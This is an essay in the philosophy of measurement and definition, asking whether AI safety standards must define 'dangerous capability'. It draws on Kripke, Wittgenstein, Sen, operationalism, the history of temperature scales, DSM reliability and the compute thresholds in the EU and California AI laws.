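On Kripke's view, having atomic number 79 (79 protons in each nucleus) is essential to being gold. Physicists worked out what atomic numbers are only in the 1910s, but an English statute of 1300 already required goldsmiths to use gold no worse than "the touch of Paris", a recognised level of purity. Assayers rubbed a piece of metal on a dark stone and compared the streak with those left by metal of known purity. England therefore had a working standard for gold about six hundred years before anyone could identify the property Kripke considers essential to it.

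The argument for putting the definition first has a false premise on either reading of "knowing what makes something gold". If it means knowing about the protons, premise 2 is false, because the assayers sorted gold well without knowing about them. If it means knowing the signs of gold, the assayers did know them, but premise 3 is false because those signs are not gold's essence.

A forger could, as a defender might answer, have fooled the assayers with an alloy that left the right streak, but they could then have weighed the piece in water or put it in nitric acid, which dissolves many cheaper metals but not gold. Gold's colour, density and resistance to acid all depend on the structure of its atoms, so the tests usually agree, and a new test can expose a fake that passed the old ones. The assayers could therefore do without a definition partly because gold is a real kind that their tests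 could detect.

People can also sort things well when the things don't all belong to a single kind. Carvers had worked jade for thousands of years when the French chemist Alexis Damour showed in 1863 that the name covers two different minerals, now called jadeite and nephrite. The carvers hadn't made a mistake, because they wanted a hard, tough, attractive stone, and both minerals fit that description.

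In 2002, the philosopher Carol Cleland and the astronomer Christopher Chyba made a related argument about life. Scientists who look for life on other planets often want to define it first, and a popular definition, which NASA has used, is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". This definition has trouble with a single rabbit, which is clearly alive but doesn't evolve, since only populations do. Cleland and Chyba argued that patching the definition would not reveal what life is, just as defining water could not reveal what water was before there was a theory of molecules. Someone in Leonardo da Vinci's time could have listed water's properties, such as being wet, transparent and a good solvent, but he could not have learned from the list that water is H₂O, or why nitric acid, then called "strong water", is something else.

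Cleland thinks we need a general theory of life before we can define it well, and that we are in a poor position to get one. All known life on earth seems to descend from a common ancestor, so biologists have in effect only one example. They can't tell which of its features all life must have and which are accidents of its history. She recommends that scientists search for life using tentative criteria, which they should expect to revise, and pay close attention to anything that doesn't fit.

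The Viking landers' search for life on Mars in 1976 is an example of the difficulty. One experiment gave the result that its designers had agreed in advance to treat as a sign of life. But another instrument found no convincing trace of organic molecules in the soil, and most scientists decided that unusual chemistry had produced the result. The criterion was still useful because scientists could use it to decide what to look for, but they were right not to treat it as conclusive.

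Cleland thinks life may well be a natural kind, and that this is a reason not to define it yet. An early definition could lead scientists to ignore the unfamiliar cases that would teach them the most. A standard for AI could go wrong in the same way if it defined "dangerous capability" by the few harms people have already studied.

### What games have in common

Some terms may also apply to things that have no common nature for research to reveal. In his *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein asks what all games have in common, and tells the reader to look and see instead of assuming that there must be something. Chess players compete to win, but patience is a card game for one player, and a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it isn't trying to win. Tennis depends much more on skill than many dice games do. Wittgenstein compares these overlapping similarities to those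 among members of a family, some of whom may share a nose and others a way of walking.

Wittgenstein thought it was only playing with words to say that all games share the property of being like chess, or like patience, or like throwing a ball. Similarly, a thread is strong because many fibres overlap, and it would be silly to insist that the overlapping is itself something that runs through the thread's whole length.

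The philosopher Bernard Suits took up the challenge in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers, for instance, want the ball in the hole but agree not to carry it there. The definition covers surprisingly many cases, so we shouldn't give up on a common property too quickly. But some children's games of make-believe have no obvious obstacle, and children learned the word "game" without difficulty before Suits defined it.

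Any two things resemble each other in some way, so family resemblance sets no limit on which new cases belong to a family. Games lack the mechanism that limits Boyd's clusters, so people who disagree about whether a new activity is a game can keep listing similarities without either side having to concede. That does little harm in ordinary conversation, but it would be a serious defect in a rule that triggers a duty.

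### Nerve agents, pathogens and danger

Safety standards combine very different sorts of terms, so each is best considered separately. "Nerve agent" plausibly names a kind. Sarin and VX differ in many ways, but both block an enzyme that the body needs to switch off signals between nerves and muscles. Some insecticides block it too. A doctor who has treated farm workers poisoned by these insecticides with the drug atropine therefore has reason to expect it to help a victim of sarin, even if she has never seen one.

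"Pathogen" is less clear. Bacteria and viruses that cause disease have no common structure, and whether a microbe causes disease depends partly on its host. The yeast *Candida albicans* lives harmlessly in many healthy people and can kill patients whose immune systems are weak. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and Liise-anne Pirofski therefore argue that virulence is not a property of a microbe by itself. Individual pathogens fit Boyd's account better. The anthrax bacterium fits it quite well, and most of what researchers learn from one sample will be true of others. But one strain that can't make the usual protective capsule is harmless enough for farmers to use as a livestock vaccine, so a standard that names the species will have to make an exception for that strain.

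Whether "capability" names an essence may depend on the ability. One model may answer a chemistry question from memory, and another by working out the reaction. They get the same score, but only the second is likely to help with a compound that nobody has written about. Which method a model uses is at least a question that researchers could settle with evidence.

"Dangerous" is a much worse candidate for a term that names an essence. The United States stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972. Because far fewer people are immune now, an outbreak would be more dangerous than it would have been then, even if the virus had not changed. How dangerous the virus is depends on who is exposed and how well they can defend themselves, so nobody could determine the danger from its genes alone.

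Whether something is dangerous is still a matter of fact. Smallpox is in fact more dangerous to people without immunity, just as a ladder can in fact be too short for a particular wall. "Dangerous" is also not quite like "game", because all dangerous things could cause serious harm. But this common property explains very little. A nerve agent, a loose roof tile and a persuasive chatbot could all hurt someone, but no shared mechanism makes them dangerous, so we learn almost nothing about the others from knowing how one of them works.

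When things belong to the same kind, people have reason to expect that what they find in one will hold for the others. Anyone who measures the melting point of one pure gold ring knows roughly the temperature at which every other pure gold ring will melt. Young children already reason this way. *Karl Popper and the Problem of Essentialism in Philosophy* cites, in defence of essentialism, an experiment in which the psychologists Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman showed four-year-olds a flamingo, a bat, and a blackbird that looked more like the bat. The children learned a new fact about the flamingo and a different one about the bat, then guessed which was true of the blackbird. They tended to choose the fact about the flamingo, going by the word "bird" rather than appearance.

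It is sensible to generalize from one bird to others, because birds share many traits we can't see, but doing the same with things called "dangerous" could mislead a regulator. Suppose she finds that training a model to refuse certain chemistry questions makes it much less useful to an amateur who wants to make a nerve agent. She then has some reason to try the same method on questions about a related poison. Her framework also lists persuasion as a dangerous capability, but that gives her no reason to expect the method to work there, so she would have to test it separately on a persuasive model.

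## Comparing without a definition

People who think a standard can simply rank models reject premise 1, that a standard must sort cases of X correctly. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues similarly about justice in *The Idea of Justice* (2008).

Sen criticizes philosophers such as John Rawls, who begin by asking what a perfectly just society would be like. He calls this approach transcendental. It divides societies into just and unjust, and since every real society is unjust, it does little to distinguish between them. At the time, more than 40 million people in the United States had no medical insurance. Sen imagines the same country with everyone insured and its other problems unchanged. Neither version is perfectly just, but we can hardly call them equally unjust.

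He argues that knowing what perfect justice is would be neither necessary nor sufficient for making such comparisons.

Comparing two things doesn't require a definition of the ideal or extreme case, because the comparison usually concerns only those two. Someone can prefer a Picasso to a Dalí without having any idea of the perfect picture. Even when we know the extreme case, it may not help. Nobody needs to know that Everest is the highest mountain in the world to compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley. A surveyor could work out that Kilimanjaro is 2,954 metres lower than Everest and McKinley 2,659 metres lower, but she would first have to measure Kilimanjaro and McKinley, and could then compare their heights directly.

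A description of a perfectly just society isn't sufficient for comparing real societies, because they fall short of perfect justice in different ways. Suppose one government censors newspapers and another lets poor people go hungry. Knowing that a perfect society would have free newspapers and enough food for everyone doesn't tell us which of the two is further from it. We would also need some way of weighing censorship against hunger.

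Sen adds that a series of comparisons may never lead to a perfect case. For example, we can always say which of two whole numbers is larger, even though there is no largest number. Comparisons are certain to identify a best option only under special conditions, such as when there are finitely many options and all of them can be ranked consistently.

### Height above sea level

Sen's argument shows that a ranking doesn't need an ideal case. A tester doesn't have to imagine the most dangerous capability possible to judge that helping an amateur make a nerve agent is more dangerous than helping him make a stink bomb.

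This result is more limited than it may seem, because the essentialist asks what makes a capability dangerous at all, not what a perfect case would be. Surveyors can compare two mountains without referring to Everest, but they still need to know what "height" means.

Even with mountains, which one is higher depends on what "higher" means. McKinley is about 300 metres higher than Kilimanjaro above sea level. But Kilimanjaro is near the equator, where the earth bulges, so its summit is more than 15 kilometres farther from the earth's centre. Surveyors get a single answer because they have agreed to measure from sea level. This is an operational definition, and they could agree on it without a theory of what height really is.

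People who compare societies often disagree about what to compare. Critics have fairly complained that most of Sen's examples, which also include a choice between red and white wine, are not about social justice. His examples show that comparison in general doesn't require an ideal, but not that people with this kind of disagreement can still rank things.

Some comparisons do depend on a reference case. A bank clerk judging which of two forged notes is better needs to know what a genuine note looks like, because a good forgery is one that resembles the real thing. Danger doesn't seem to depend on resemblance. Help making a nerve agent is dangerous because people could die, whether or not it resembles some more dangerous capability.

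### Two welfare states

The political philosopher Laura Valentini, in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*, thinks that if Sen's easy cases show we don't need a theory of perfect justice, they also show we don't need any theory of justice. A society that arrests people arbitrarily is clearly less just than an otherwise identical one that doesn't, and we can see this without any theory. People want theories for the cases that leave them unsure or divided, such as whether it is worse for a society to arrest some citizens arbitrarily or to leave some of them destitute.

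Robeyns (2010) gives a more detailed example in *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice*, on the blog Crooked Timber. One welfare state has low taxes, little job security and many working poor. Another has high taxes, a decent minimum wage and generous benefits, but more long-term unemployment. To say which is more just, we have to decide whether poverty is worse than being trapped in unemployment. Robeyns argues that people who debate this appeal to transcendental principles, such as an account of equal opportunity.

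They probably do appeal to general principles. But they need principles about which losses matter more, and someone could have those without being able to describe a perfectly just society. In her own defence of Rawls, for example, Valentini points out that his theory gives basic liberties priority over fair equality of opportunity, and gives both priority over his principle for distributing income. That order of priority is enough to rank many imperfect societies without a description of a perfect one.

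Other critics claim that every comparative approach, including Sen's, has a transcendental element. This is plausible if any general principle counts as such an element, but then the claim doesn't weaken Sen's argument about ideal cases. If the element has to be a conception of the perfect case, the mountains are a counterexample, because we can compare their heights without a conception of a perfect mountain.

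Robeyns has two further arguments. One is about people who deny that any injustice remains. Many citizens of liberal countries believe that men and women are already treated justly, and she thinks the only way to answer them is to state what full gender justice requires and show that their country doesn't meet it. A commenter called chris replied that it would be enough to describe a possible society more just than the present one, even if it had faults of its own.

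The reply seems right. The chemistry trial would refute a company's claim that its model was not dangerous, and nobody would have to describe a perfectly safe model.

Robeyns's last argument uses numbers. Suppose a perfectly just society would score 100 and ours scores 50. One reform would raise us to 70 but keep us from ever getting beyond 80. Another would raise us only to 55 at first but later let us reach 95. If we compare only the first steps, we will choose the wrong reform. She concludes that we need to know our final goal.

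The same commenter objected that we could just compare the two endpoints. We should prefer 95 to 80 (if the wait is worth it), and we don't need 100 to judge that. If we didn't know where the reforms would lead, we couldn't find out from a picture of the perfect society. Her example is a good reason to look further ahead, but it doesn't show that we need an ideal.

An ideal may still be useful for other purposes. Barrett (2026), in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, separates the question of whether an ideal provides a benchmark for comparing societies from the question of whether it provides a target for long-term reform. Pablo Gilabert's *Comparative Assessments of Justice, Political Feasibility, and Ideal Theory* argues that philosophers shouldn't avoid ambitious theories, including theories of perfect justice, as long as they think carefully about what is feasible. One could accept this and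 still think a tester can rank two models today without a theory of perfect safety.

### Three models and three hazards

Suppose that a tester scores three models on three hazards, where a higher score means a greater hazard:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Breaking into computers | Evading human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 40 | 70 | 25 |

Model A scores 10 points higher than model B on every hazard. One option dominates another when it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, so A dominates B. The tester can therefore rank A as more hazardous without deciding how much each hazard matters. If she gives the hazards any weights that add up to 1, A's total will still be 10 points higher than B's.

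A and C are harder to compare. A scores higher on chemical weapons and on evading oversight, but C scores much higher on breaking into computers. With equal weights, C comes out ahead:

A: (60 + 40 + 30) / 3 ≈ 43.3

C: (40 + 70 + 25) / 3 = 45

If the tester gives chemical weapons a weight of 0.6 and the other hazards 0.2 each, A comes out ahead:

A: 0.6 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 30 = 50

C: 0.6 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.2 × 25 = 43

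More generally, if chemical weapons get weight w and the other two split the rest equally, A's total is 35 + 25w and C's is 47.5 − 7.5w. The totals are equal when w is 5/13, or about 0.38, and A is ahead whenever w is larger.

Dominance gives a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. In this example it ranks A above B but doesn't determine where C belongs. In the talk published as Carnegie Council's *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen says that people who reason together about justice should expect a partial ordering. They can agree that abolishing slavery makes a society more just, but they may never settle, on grounds of justice alone, whether a top tax rate of 40 per cent is more just than one of 41.

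In his best-known example of an unranked case, three children want the same flute. One is the only child who can play it, another has no other toys, and the third made it. If we score the children on skill, need and labour, each comes first on one dimension, so none dominates the others.

A committee can often make more comparisons than dominance allows without agreeing on exact weights. Suppose its members give chemical weapons weights of 0.65, 0.7 and 0.9. Any weight above 0.6 puts A ahead of C, however the remaining weight is divided, so every member must rank A above C. They can publish that ranking and keep arguing about the weights.

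They could also copy the structure of Rawls's theory and give one hazard absolute priority. If chemical weapons come first and the other scores only break ties, the ranking is A, B, C. This rule ranks every model when the first scores all differ, but it would place a model with a score of 41 on chemical weapons and zero on everything else above C, even though C is very good at breaking into computers.

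Choosing weights means judging what matters. An essentialist might say that the correct weights follow from the nature of danger, and that the committee is looking for this nature without admitting it. But the members may have different reasons for their weights. One may think that a chemical attack would kill more people, and another that companies can repair their computers but nobody can bring back the dead. They may also care about things other than danger. *On Sen on comparative justice* (2013) argues that if values are plural, as Sen suggests, justice is only one of them and shouldn't frame all our thinking about politics. Similarly, a committee that has to restrict either A or C may choose the one that hospitals need less.

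The dispute about persuasion comes back when someone has to choose the columns. Suppose one expert adds persuasion to the table, and A scores 10 on it and B scores 35. A no longer dominates B, because B scores higher on persuasion. An expert who thinks persuasion isn't a danger will leave the column out and keep the old ranking. So dominance can settle a comparison only after people have agreed on which capabilities to compare. They can agree on that list without agreeing on an essence, but the list is part of what a definition of "dangerous capability" would have given them.

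### Fewer events on the road

A ranking also needs comparable data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines the public records on self-driving cars. California has required companies that test these cars to report their mileage and their disengagements, which are times when the automated system stops driving or a human driver takes over. The state's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's activity, and they were never meant to rank companies, so the company with the fewest disengagements doesn't necessarily have the safest cars.

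Invented figures for two companies show how badly a simple count can mislead:

| Roads | Company P | Company Q |
|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 18 events in 900,000 miles | 1 event in 100,000 miles |
| City streets | 12 events in 100,000 miles | 10 events in 100,000 miles |
| All roads | 30 events in 1,000,000 miles | 11 events in 200,000 miles |

Company Q had fewer events per 100,000 miles than Company P, both on motorways (1 against 2) and in cities (10 against 12). P looks safer on the overall rate (3 against 5.5) only because Q did half its driving in cities, where both companies have higher rates. Q also had fewer events in total, but it drove much less.

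Even the separate rates may not show whose cars are safer. A company that told its human drivers to take over at the first sign of a problem would report more disengagements and might have fewer crashes.

Crashes are closer to what people care about, and federal rules require companies to report many of them. But Lin and colleagues note that these reports can be incomplete, that several may describe the same crash, and that some companies learn more than others about what happened to their cars. The reports also aren't adjusted for how far the cars drove.

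Lin and colleagues prefer a study that compared 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, without a human driver, with benchmarks for human drivers, because it includes the mileage that the crash reports lack. Its conclusions apply only to similar roads and conditions. Because Waymo was involved in the study, Lin and colleagues recommend that independent researchers repeat such work where they can. Severe crashes are also so rare that demonstrating a difference in safety can take hundreds of millions of miles.

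The same problem arises with chatbots as with cars. If one chatbot has ten times as many users as another, people will probably report more harm from it, even if conversations with the two are equally safe.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract". Before comparing systems, evaluators should state which capability they are comparing, how many opportunities each system had to fail, and under what conditions. They should also explain how events get into the records and who controls the data. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper doesn't estimate how safe any company's cars are.

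The contract's first requirement is to define the capability, which an essentialist may welcome. But "crashes that injure someone, per million miles on city streets" would be a good enough definition for many comparisons. People who disagree about what safety is could all use it, and anyone who thought it left something out could add a second comparison.

### As advanced as the most advanced

A regulator who knows that model A is more hazardous than model B still doesn't know whether to restrict A, both or neither. If every score in the table were a tenth as large, A would still rank above B, though both might then be harmless. She also can't just keep asking for a safer model, because a developer can nearly always make a model a little safer by making it less useful.

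Valentini raises a similar problem about justice. There may be a point at which a society is fully just and making it more just no longer makes sense. If so, we need to know where that point is to decide whether to keep changing our institutions or preserve them. This is a better argument for a non-comparative standard than the arguments about hard comparisons, because a ranking alone doesn't determine where to stop. But it doesn't show that the standard must state an essence, since people can also choose a stopping point.

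The European Union's AI Act tries to get a category out of a comparison. Article 3 defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models, which are models that can do many different kinds of task. The Act treats a model with such capabilities as posing systemic risk, and its developer then has extra duties, such as assessing the risks and reporting serious incidents. (The Act also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than a certain amount of computation.)

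The definition spares lawmakers from listing the capabilities that matter. But as with the clerk's test for forged banknotes, nobody can apply it without first identifying the reference case. If the scores in the earlier table measured capabilities, either A or C could count as the most advanced model, since neither dominates the other. Whether C matched A would depend on how the capabilities were weighted, which the phrase "most advanced" doesn't specify.

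The most advanced model will also always meet the definition, because it matches itself. It would have high-impact capabilities in this sense even if every model in the world were too weak to do any harm. And the definition would exclude a model that could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent if that model were well behind the leaders.

The category also drifts as models improve, so a model's abilities alone don't determine whether it belongs. Suppose a model matched the leading models when its developer released it, but two years later the leaders are far ahead. If "most advanced" means the most advanced today, the old model no longer meets the definition, though its abilities haven't changed. If it means the most advanced at the time of release, the old model still meets the definition, but a new model with exactly the same abilities does not.

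Drift could be an advantage in a law that is mainly about surprises. Danger depends partly on defences, and people have had more time to prepare for what older models can do. For example, by the time a model is two years old, companies may have fixed the software flaws it can find. But this doesn't apply to every harm, since instructions for making a nerve agent don't become less dangerous when a better model appears.

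Comparative standards don't have to drift, because the reference can be fixed. The English statute used a fixed one for gold, "the touch of Paris". If it had required gold as pure as the purest on sale, it would have become stricter whenever refiners improved. A regulator could likewise keep one old model available and compare each new model with it on the same tests. She would then have to explain why the duty should begin at that model's level rather than a weaker one's.

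## Definition by measurement procedure

The American physicist Percy Bridgman held that we define a term by saying how to measure it. His laboratory at Harvard produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before, at which every existing gauge failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) attributes his worry about unmeasurable concepts partly to this experience.

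In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman claimed that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", a view called operationalism. He thought that physicists know what length is if they can find the length of any object, and that they need nothing more. He contrasted this approach with definitions that list properties, such as Newton's definition of absolute time, which "flows equably without regard to anything external". Nothing guarantees that anything in the world has the listed properties, and Bridgman thought experiments had found nothing with the properties Newton listed.

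If a term's meaning is just the procedure for measuring it, a tester with a procedure for detecting dangerous capabilities already knows everything about what makes a capability dangerous.

### Rods and light beams

We can measure a house by laying a rod along it repeatedly and counting the rod lengths. On a large piece of land, a surveyor measures one base line with a tape, sights distant points from both ends, and calculates the other distances from the angles. Her method assumes that light travels in straight lines and that the angles obey Euclid's geometry.

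Bridgman called the first kind of length tactual and the second optical. He thought that, strictly speaking, they are different concepts and should have different names. We can use one name in practice because nobody has found a difference between the results where both methods work. But nobody can measure the distance to a star with a rod, so he thought that saying a star is some number of light years away was an entirely different kind of statement from saying a goal post is 100 metres away.

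The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that every new procedure would then create a new concept. Physicists would have endless concepts of length and temperature, and no hope of a simple theory connecting them. Bridgman could reply that people should show that two procedures measure the same thing before assuming it. However, if a length is just a procedure, it is hard to see what the "same thing" could be. *Operationism again* points out that a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly might both read 37, and that the match would mean nothing without an underlying concept.

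Another objection, which the philosopher Donald Gillies emphasised, is that a procedure could never be mistaken if it defined the term. In the 1730s the explorer Johann Gmelin recorded a temperature of −120°F in Siberia. The case appears in NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of that name. Gmelin's reading was far too low because his mercury had frozen, and mercury shrinks when it freezes, at about −38°F. If "temperature" just meant what a mercury thermometer shows, his reading would have been correct by definition.

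An operationalist could answer that the proper procedure requires liquid mercury. That rule is sensible, but people adopted it because they had reason to think the reading was false, and they could not have got that reason from the procedure alone.

### Definitions as tools

A milder reading of operationalism avoids both objections. The philosopher Uljana Feest argues that psychologists who gave operational definitions were giving only a partial, provisional account of how they used a term. Edward Tolman, for example, measured hunger in rats by the time since their last meal, but he did not deny that hunger was a feeling. If a sick rat ignored its food after a day without any, a researcher could conclude that the measure had failed for that rat and look for a better measure.

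Feest writes in The Psychologist that someone with a hunch about a new kind of memory can reasonably pick one test and use it to learn more, which may lead to other tests. A definition based on such a test comes at the start of an inquiry, as the defender of premise 2 wants, but it isn't meant to state an essence.

Chang defends a similar view with the case of Josiah Wedgwood, the English potter, whose kilns were hot enough to melt glass thermometers. Wedgwood noticed that clay shrinks at great heat, and he used the shrinkage to measure temperature. When he later converted his scale to Fahrenheit, he calculated that his air furnace reached 21,877°F. The chemist John Daniell didn't believe such figures. Anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, but on Wedgwood's scale its melting point was four and a half times the temperature of red heat.

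Daniell based this criticism on what people knew about fires, fuel and molten metal, and did not need the true definition of temperature to make it. As Chang argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a concept has many uses besides measurement, and people can judge a procedure by how well it fits with those uses.

### From warm hands to fixed points

People first judged temperature by touch. But if someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm water, it will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The water can hardly be both, so touch must be unreliable, at least sometimes.

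The next step was the thermoscope, which has a fluid that expands and contracts but no numbered scale. It could show that one bath was hotter than another, but not by how much. People first trusted thermoscopes because they broadly agreed with the sense of touch, and then used them to correct it. Chang compares this to looking at his scratched glasses while wearing them and still seeing well enough to notice the scratches.

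A numerical temperature scale needs fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained, in a passage that NYU quotes, that each maker marked his thermometers by private standards "without any agreement or reference to one another". Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* recounts that even the best eighteenth-century thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water, which had seemed an obvious fixed point, and that the Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776 to deal with the problem.

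Air pressure explained some of the variation in water's boiling point. The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc found another cause, dissolved air, when he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove it. The water then reached 112.2°C at normal pressure before boiling explosively. Scientists eventually got a steadier fixed point by holding the thermometer in the steam above the water and specifying the pressure. They found this reliable procedure before they knew what temperature was.

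### A circle, and Regnault's way round it

Thermometers that agree at two fixed points can disagree between them, and the fixed points don't determine which is right. Suppose we fill three thermometers with mercury, alcohol and water, mark 0 and 100 on each at the freezing and boiling points of water, and divide the space between into equal parts. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

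We want to know the temperature, X, but we can see only the height of a liquid, Y. We therefore need a law, X = f(Y), that gives the temperature for each height. To discover the law by experiment, we would have to compare heights with known temperatures, but we know temperatures only from thermometers.

De Luc tried to find out which thermometer fluid was most accurate by mixing hot and cold water. He reasoned that equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should give a mixture at 50, which a good thermometer would show. He worked on a scale from 0 to 80, and for a mixture that should have been at 40, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water only 19.2. He concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree. The chemist John Dalton rejected that assumption, and neither man could test it directly without a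 thermometer he already trusted.

The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault asked for less in the 1840s. If a type of thermometer is accurate, then all thermometers of that type should at least give the same reading in the same place. He compared mercury thermometers made from different glass, and NYU reproduces his results:

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the two |
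|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

At most one of the two mercury readings in each row can be the true temperature. When Regnault compared air thermometers filled to different densities, their readings stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. He decided to use only air thermometers for temperatures above 100°C.

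Regnault assumed that a real property has only one value in a given situation, but he needed almost no theory of heat. His test could expose a bad type of thermometer but could not prove that a good one was correct. If two types had each passed the test but given different readings, he would have needed some other way to choose between them.

The theory came later. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale that did not depend on any particular substance. In its mature form, it uses an ideal heat engine, which takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives off heat Q₂ at a lower temperature T₂. The scale makes the ratio of the temperatures equal to the ratio of the heats:

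T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Thomson and James Joule studied how real gases change temperature as they expand. This let them estimate how far a gas thermometer departs from Thomson's temperature scale. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* credits them with establishing that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with the scale in practice. Scientists could also use the theory to correct the small errors that remained.

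### Correction by repetition

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they have reason to doubt, use it to learn something, and use what they learn to improve the standard.

A simpler case, which NYU takes from Chang, shows how this can work. Someone wants to know the temperature of a mixture of hot and cold water, but her vessel will warm or cool the mixture unless the vessel starts at the mixture's temperature, which she doesn't yet know. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the hot and cold water, measuring the mixture, then bringing the vessel to the measured temperature and repeating the experiment.

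Suppose she mixes one litre at 20°C with two litres at 80°C, which would give 60°C if the vessel had no effect. If the vessel absorbs a quarter as much heat per degree as the water does, it contributes a fifth of the result:

Vessel at 50: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58

Vessel at 58: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 58 = 59.6

Vessel at 59.6: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 59.6 = 59.92

Each error is a fifth of the one before. She doesn't need to know that the answer is 60, because she can stop when the vessel and the mixture are close enough in temperature.

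Repeating a measurement procedure doesn't always bring it closer to an answer, because each round could make the error larger. Temperature measurement succeeded partly because instruments of quite different designs gave similar readings over a wide range. *On Inventing Temperature and the realness of properties*, a post by a member of the AI testing organisation METR, takes such agreement as evidence that the instruments are detecting one real property, but acknowledges that it isn't proof, since two different properties can rise and fall together in the cases people have examined.

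According to the post, tests of AI capability probably won't converge on a single quantity, even as testers improve them. The ranking of two models can depend on which tasks we care about, just as the ranking of models A and C depended on the weights.

### Psychiatrists who agreed on the criteria

In the 1970s, psychoanalysts and biologically minded psychiatrists had very different ideas about what depression was. The third edition of the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, DSM-III, published in 1980, mostly left the causes of disorders open and gave explicit criteria. To be diagnosed with a major depressive episode, a patient needed low mood or loss of interest, plus at least four of eight listed symptoms nearly every day for two weeks, with some exclusions.

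Researchers measured agreement between clinicians with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two clinicians each diagnose depression in a random half of the same patients, they will agree about half the time. If they instead agree on 80 per cent of patients, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

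Under the first two editions of the DSM, clinicians' agreement on the main categories was usually only fair or poor. *DSM-III field trials* (1979) reports results for 281 adults. For the main clinical disorders, kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.78 when both clinicians attended the same interview and 0.66 when they interviewed the patient separately. For personality disorders and specific developmental disorders, the corresponding values were 0.61 and 0.54. The new criteria may explain the improvement, but clinicians chose which patients to include, which could have inflated the results.

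*The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* describes a stricter procedure, in which two clinicians interviewed each patient independently. Kappa for major depression was only 0.28, although the criteria were similar to the older ones. Explicit criteria still leave a clinician to decide whether a patient's tiredness is bad enough to count, and patients may describe it differently on different days.

Even perfect agreement among clinicians would not have shown that the diagnostic categories were good. Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. Two clinicians could easily have agreed on which patients were gay, but they would have been wrong to call those patients ill for that reason. Psychiatrists therefore distinguish reliability, which is whether clinicians reach the same diagnosis, from validity, which is roughly whether the diagnosis picks out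 a genuine disorder. Reliability is commonly considered necessary for validity but not sufficient.

The criteria for depression show why validity remained in dispute. One patient might have poor appetite, insomnia, slowed movements and fatigue. Another might have lost interest in everything, feel worthless, be unable to concentrate and think about death. Both could have low mood and meet the criteria for depression without sharing any of the eight listed symptoms, so it is not obvious that they have the same illness.

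In 2013 Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, praised the manual for its reliability but criticised its lack of validity. His institute had begun a programme to study mental disorders through biology and behaviour without starting from the manual's categories. Tsou (2016), in *Natural kinds, psychiatric classification and the history of the DSM*, argues that some of the categories, including schizophrenia and depression, are natural kinds because stable biological mechanisms produce their typical features, a view close to Boyd's account of tigers. Kendler, in *Toward a limited realism for psychiatric nosology*, asks whether psychiatric categories are true or only useful for prediction and treatment. He proposes a limited realism, on which a diagnosis has a stronger claim to be real the better it fits with what else we know.

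By that standard, temperature does much better than depression. Psychiatrists can compare a diagnosis with family history, the course of the illness and the effects of treatment, but these often don't match the diagnostic categories. The same drugs help many people with depression and many with anxiety disorders. Revising the criteria every decade or two won't necessarily bring psychiatrists closer to a correct classification, because they have few independent checks that agree with one another. Still, clinicians who use the same criteria can compare results, which may help them find out which categories to abandon.

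### Counting the operations used in training

Some AI laws use definitions that are almost purely operational, in Bridgman's sense. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (roughly, one trained on broad data for many uses) trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵.

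An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. For many language models, engineers estimate the total with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and the tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. For each token, a model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about

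6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵

operations. That is above the European limit but well below California's.

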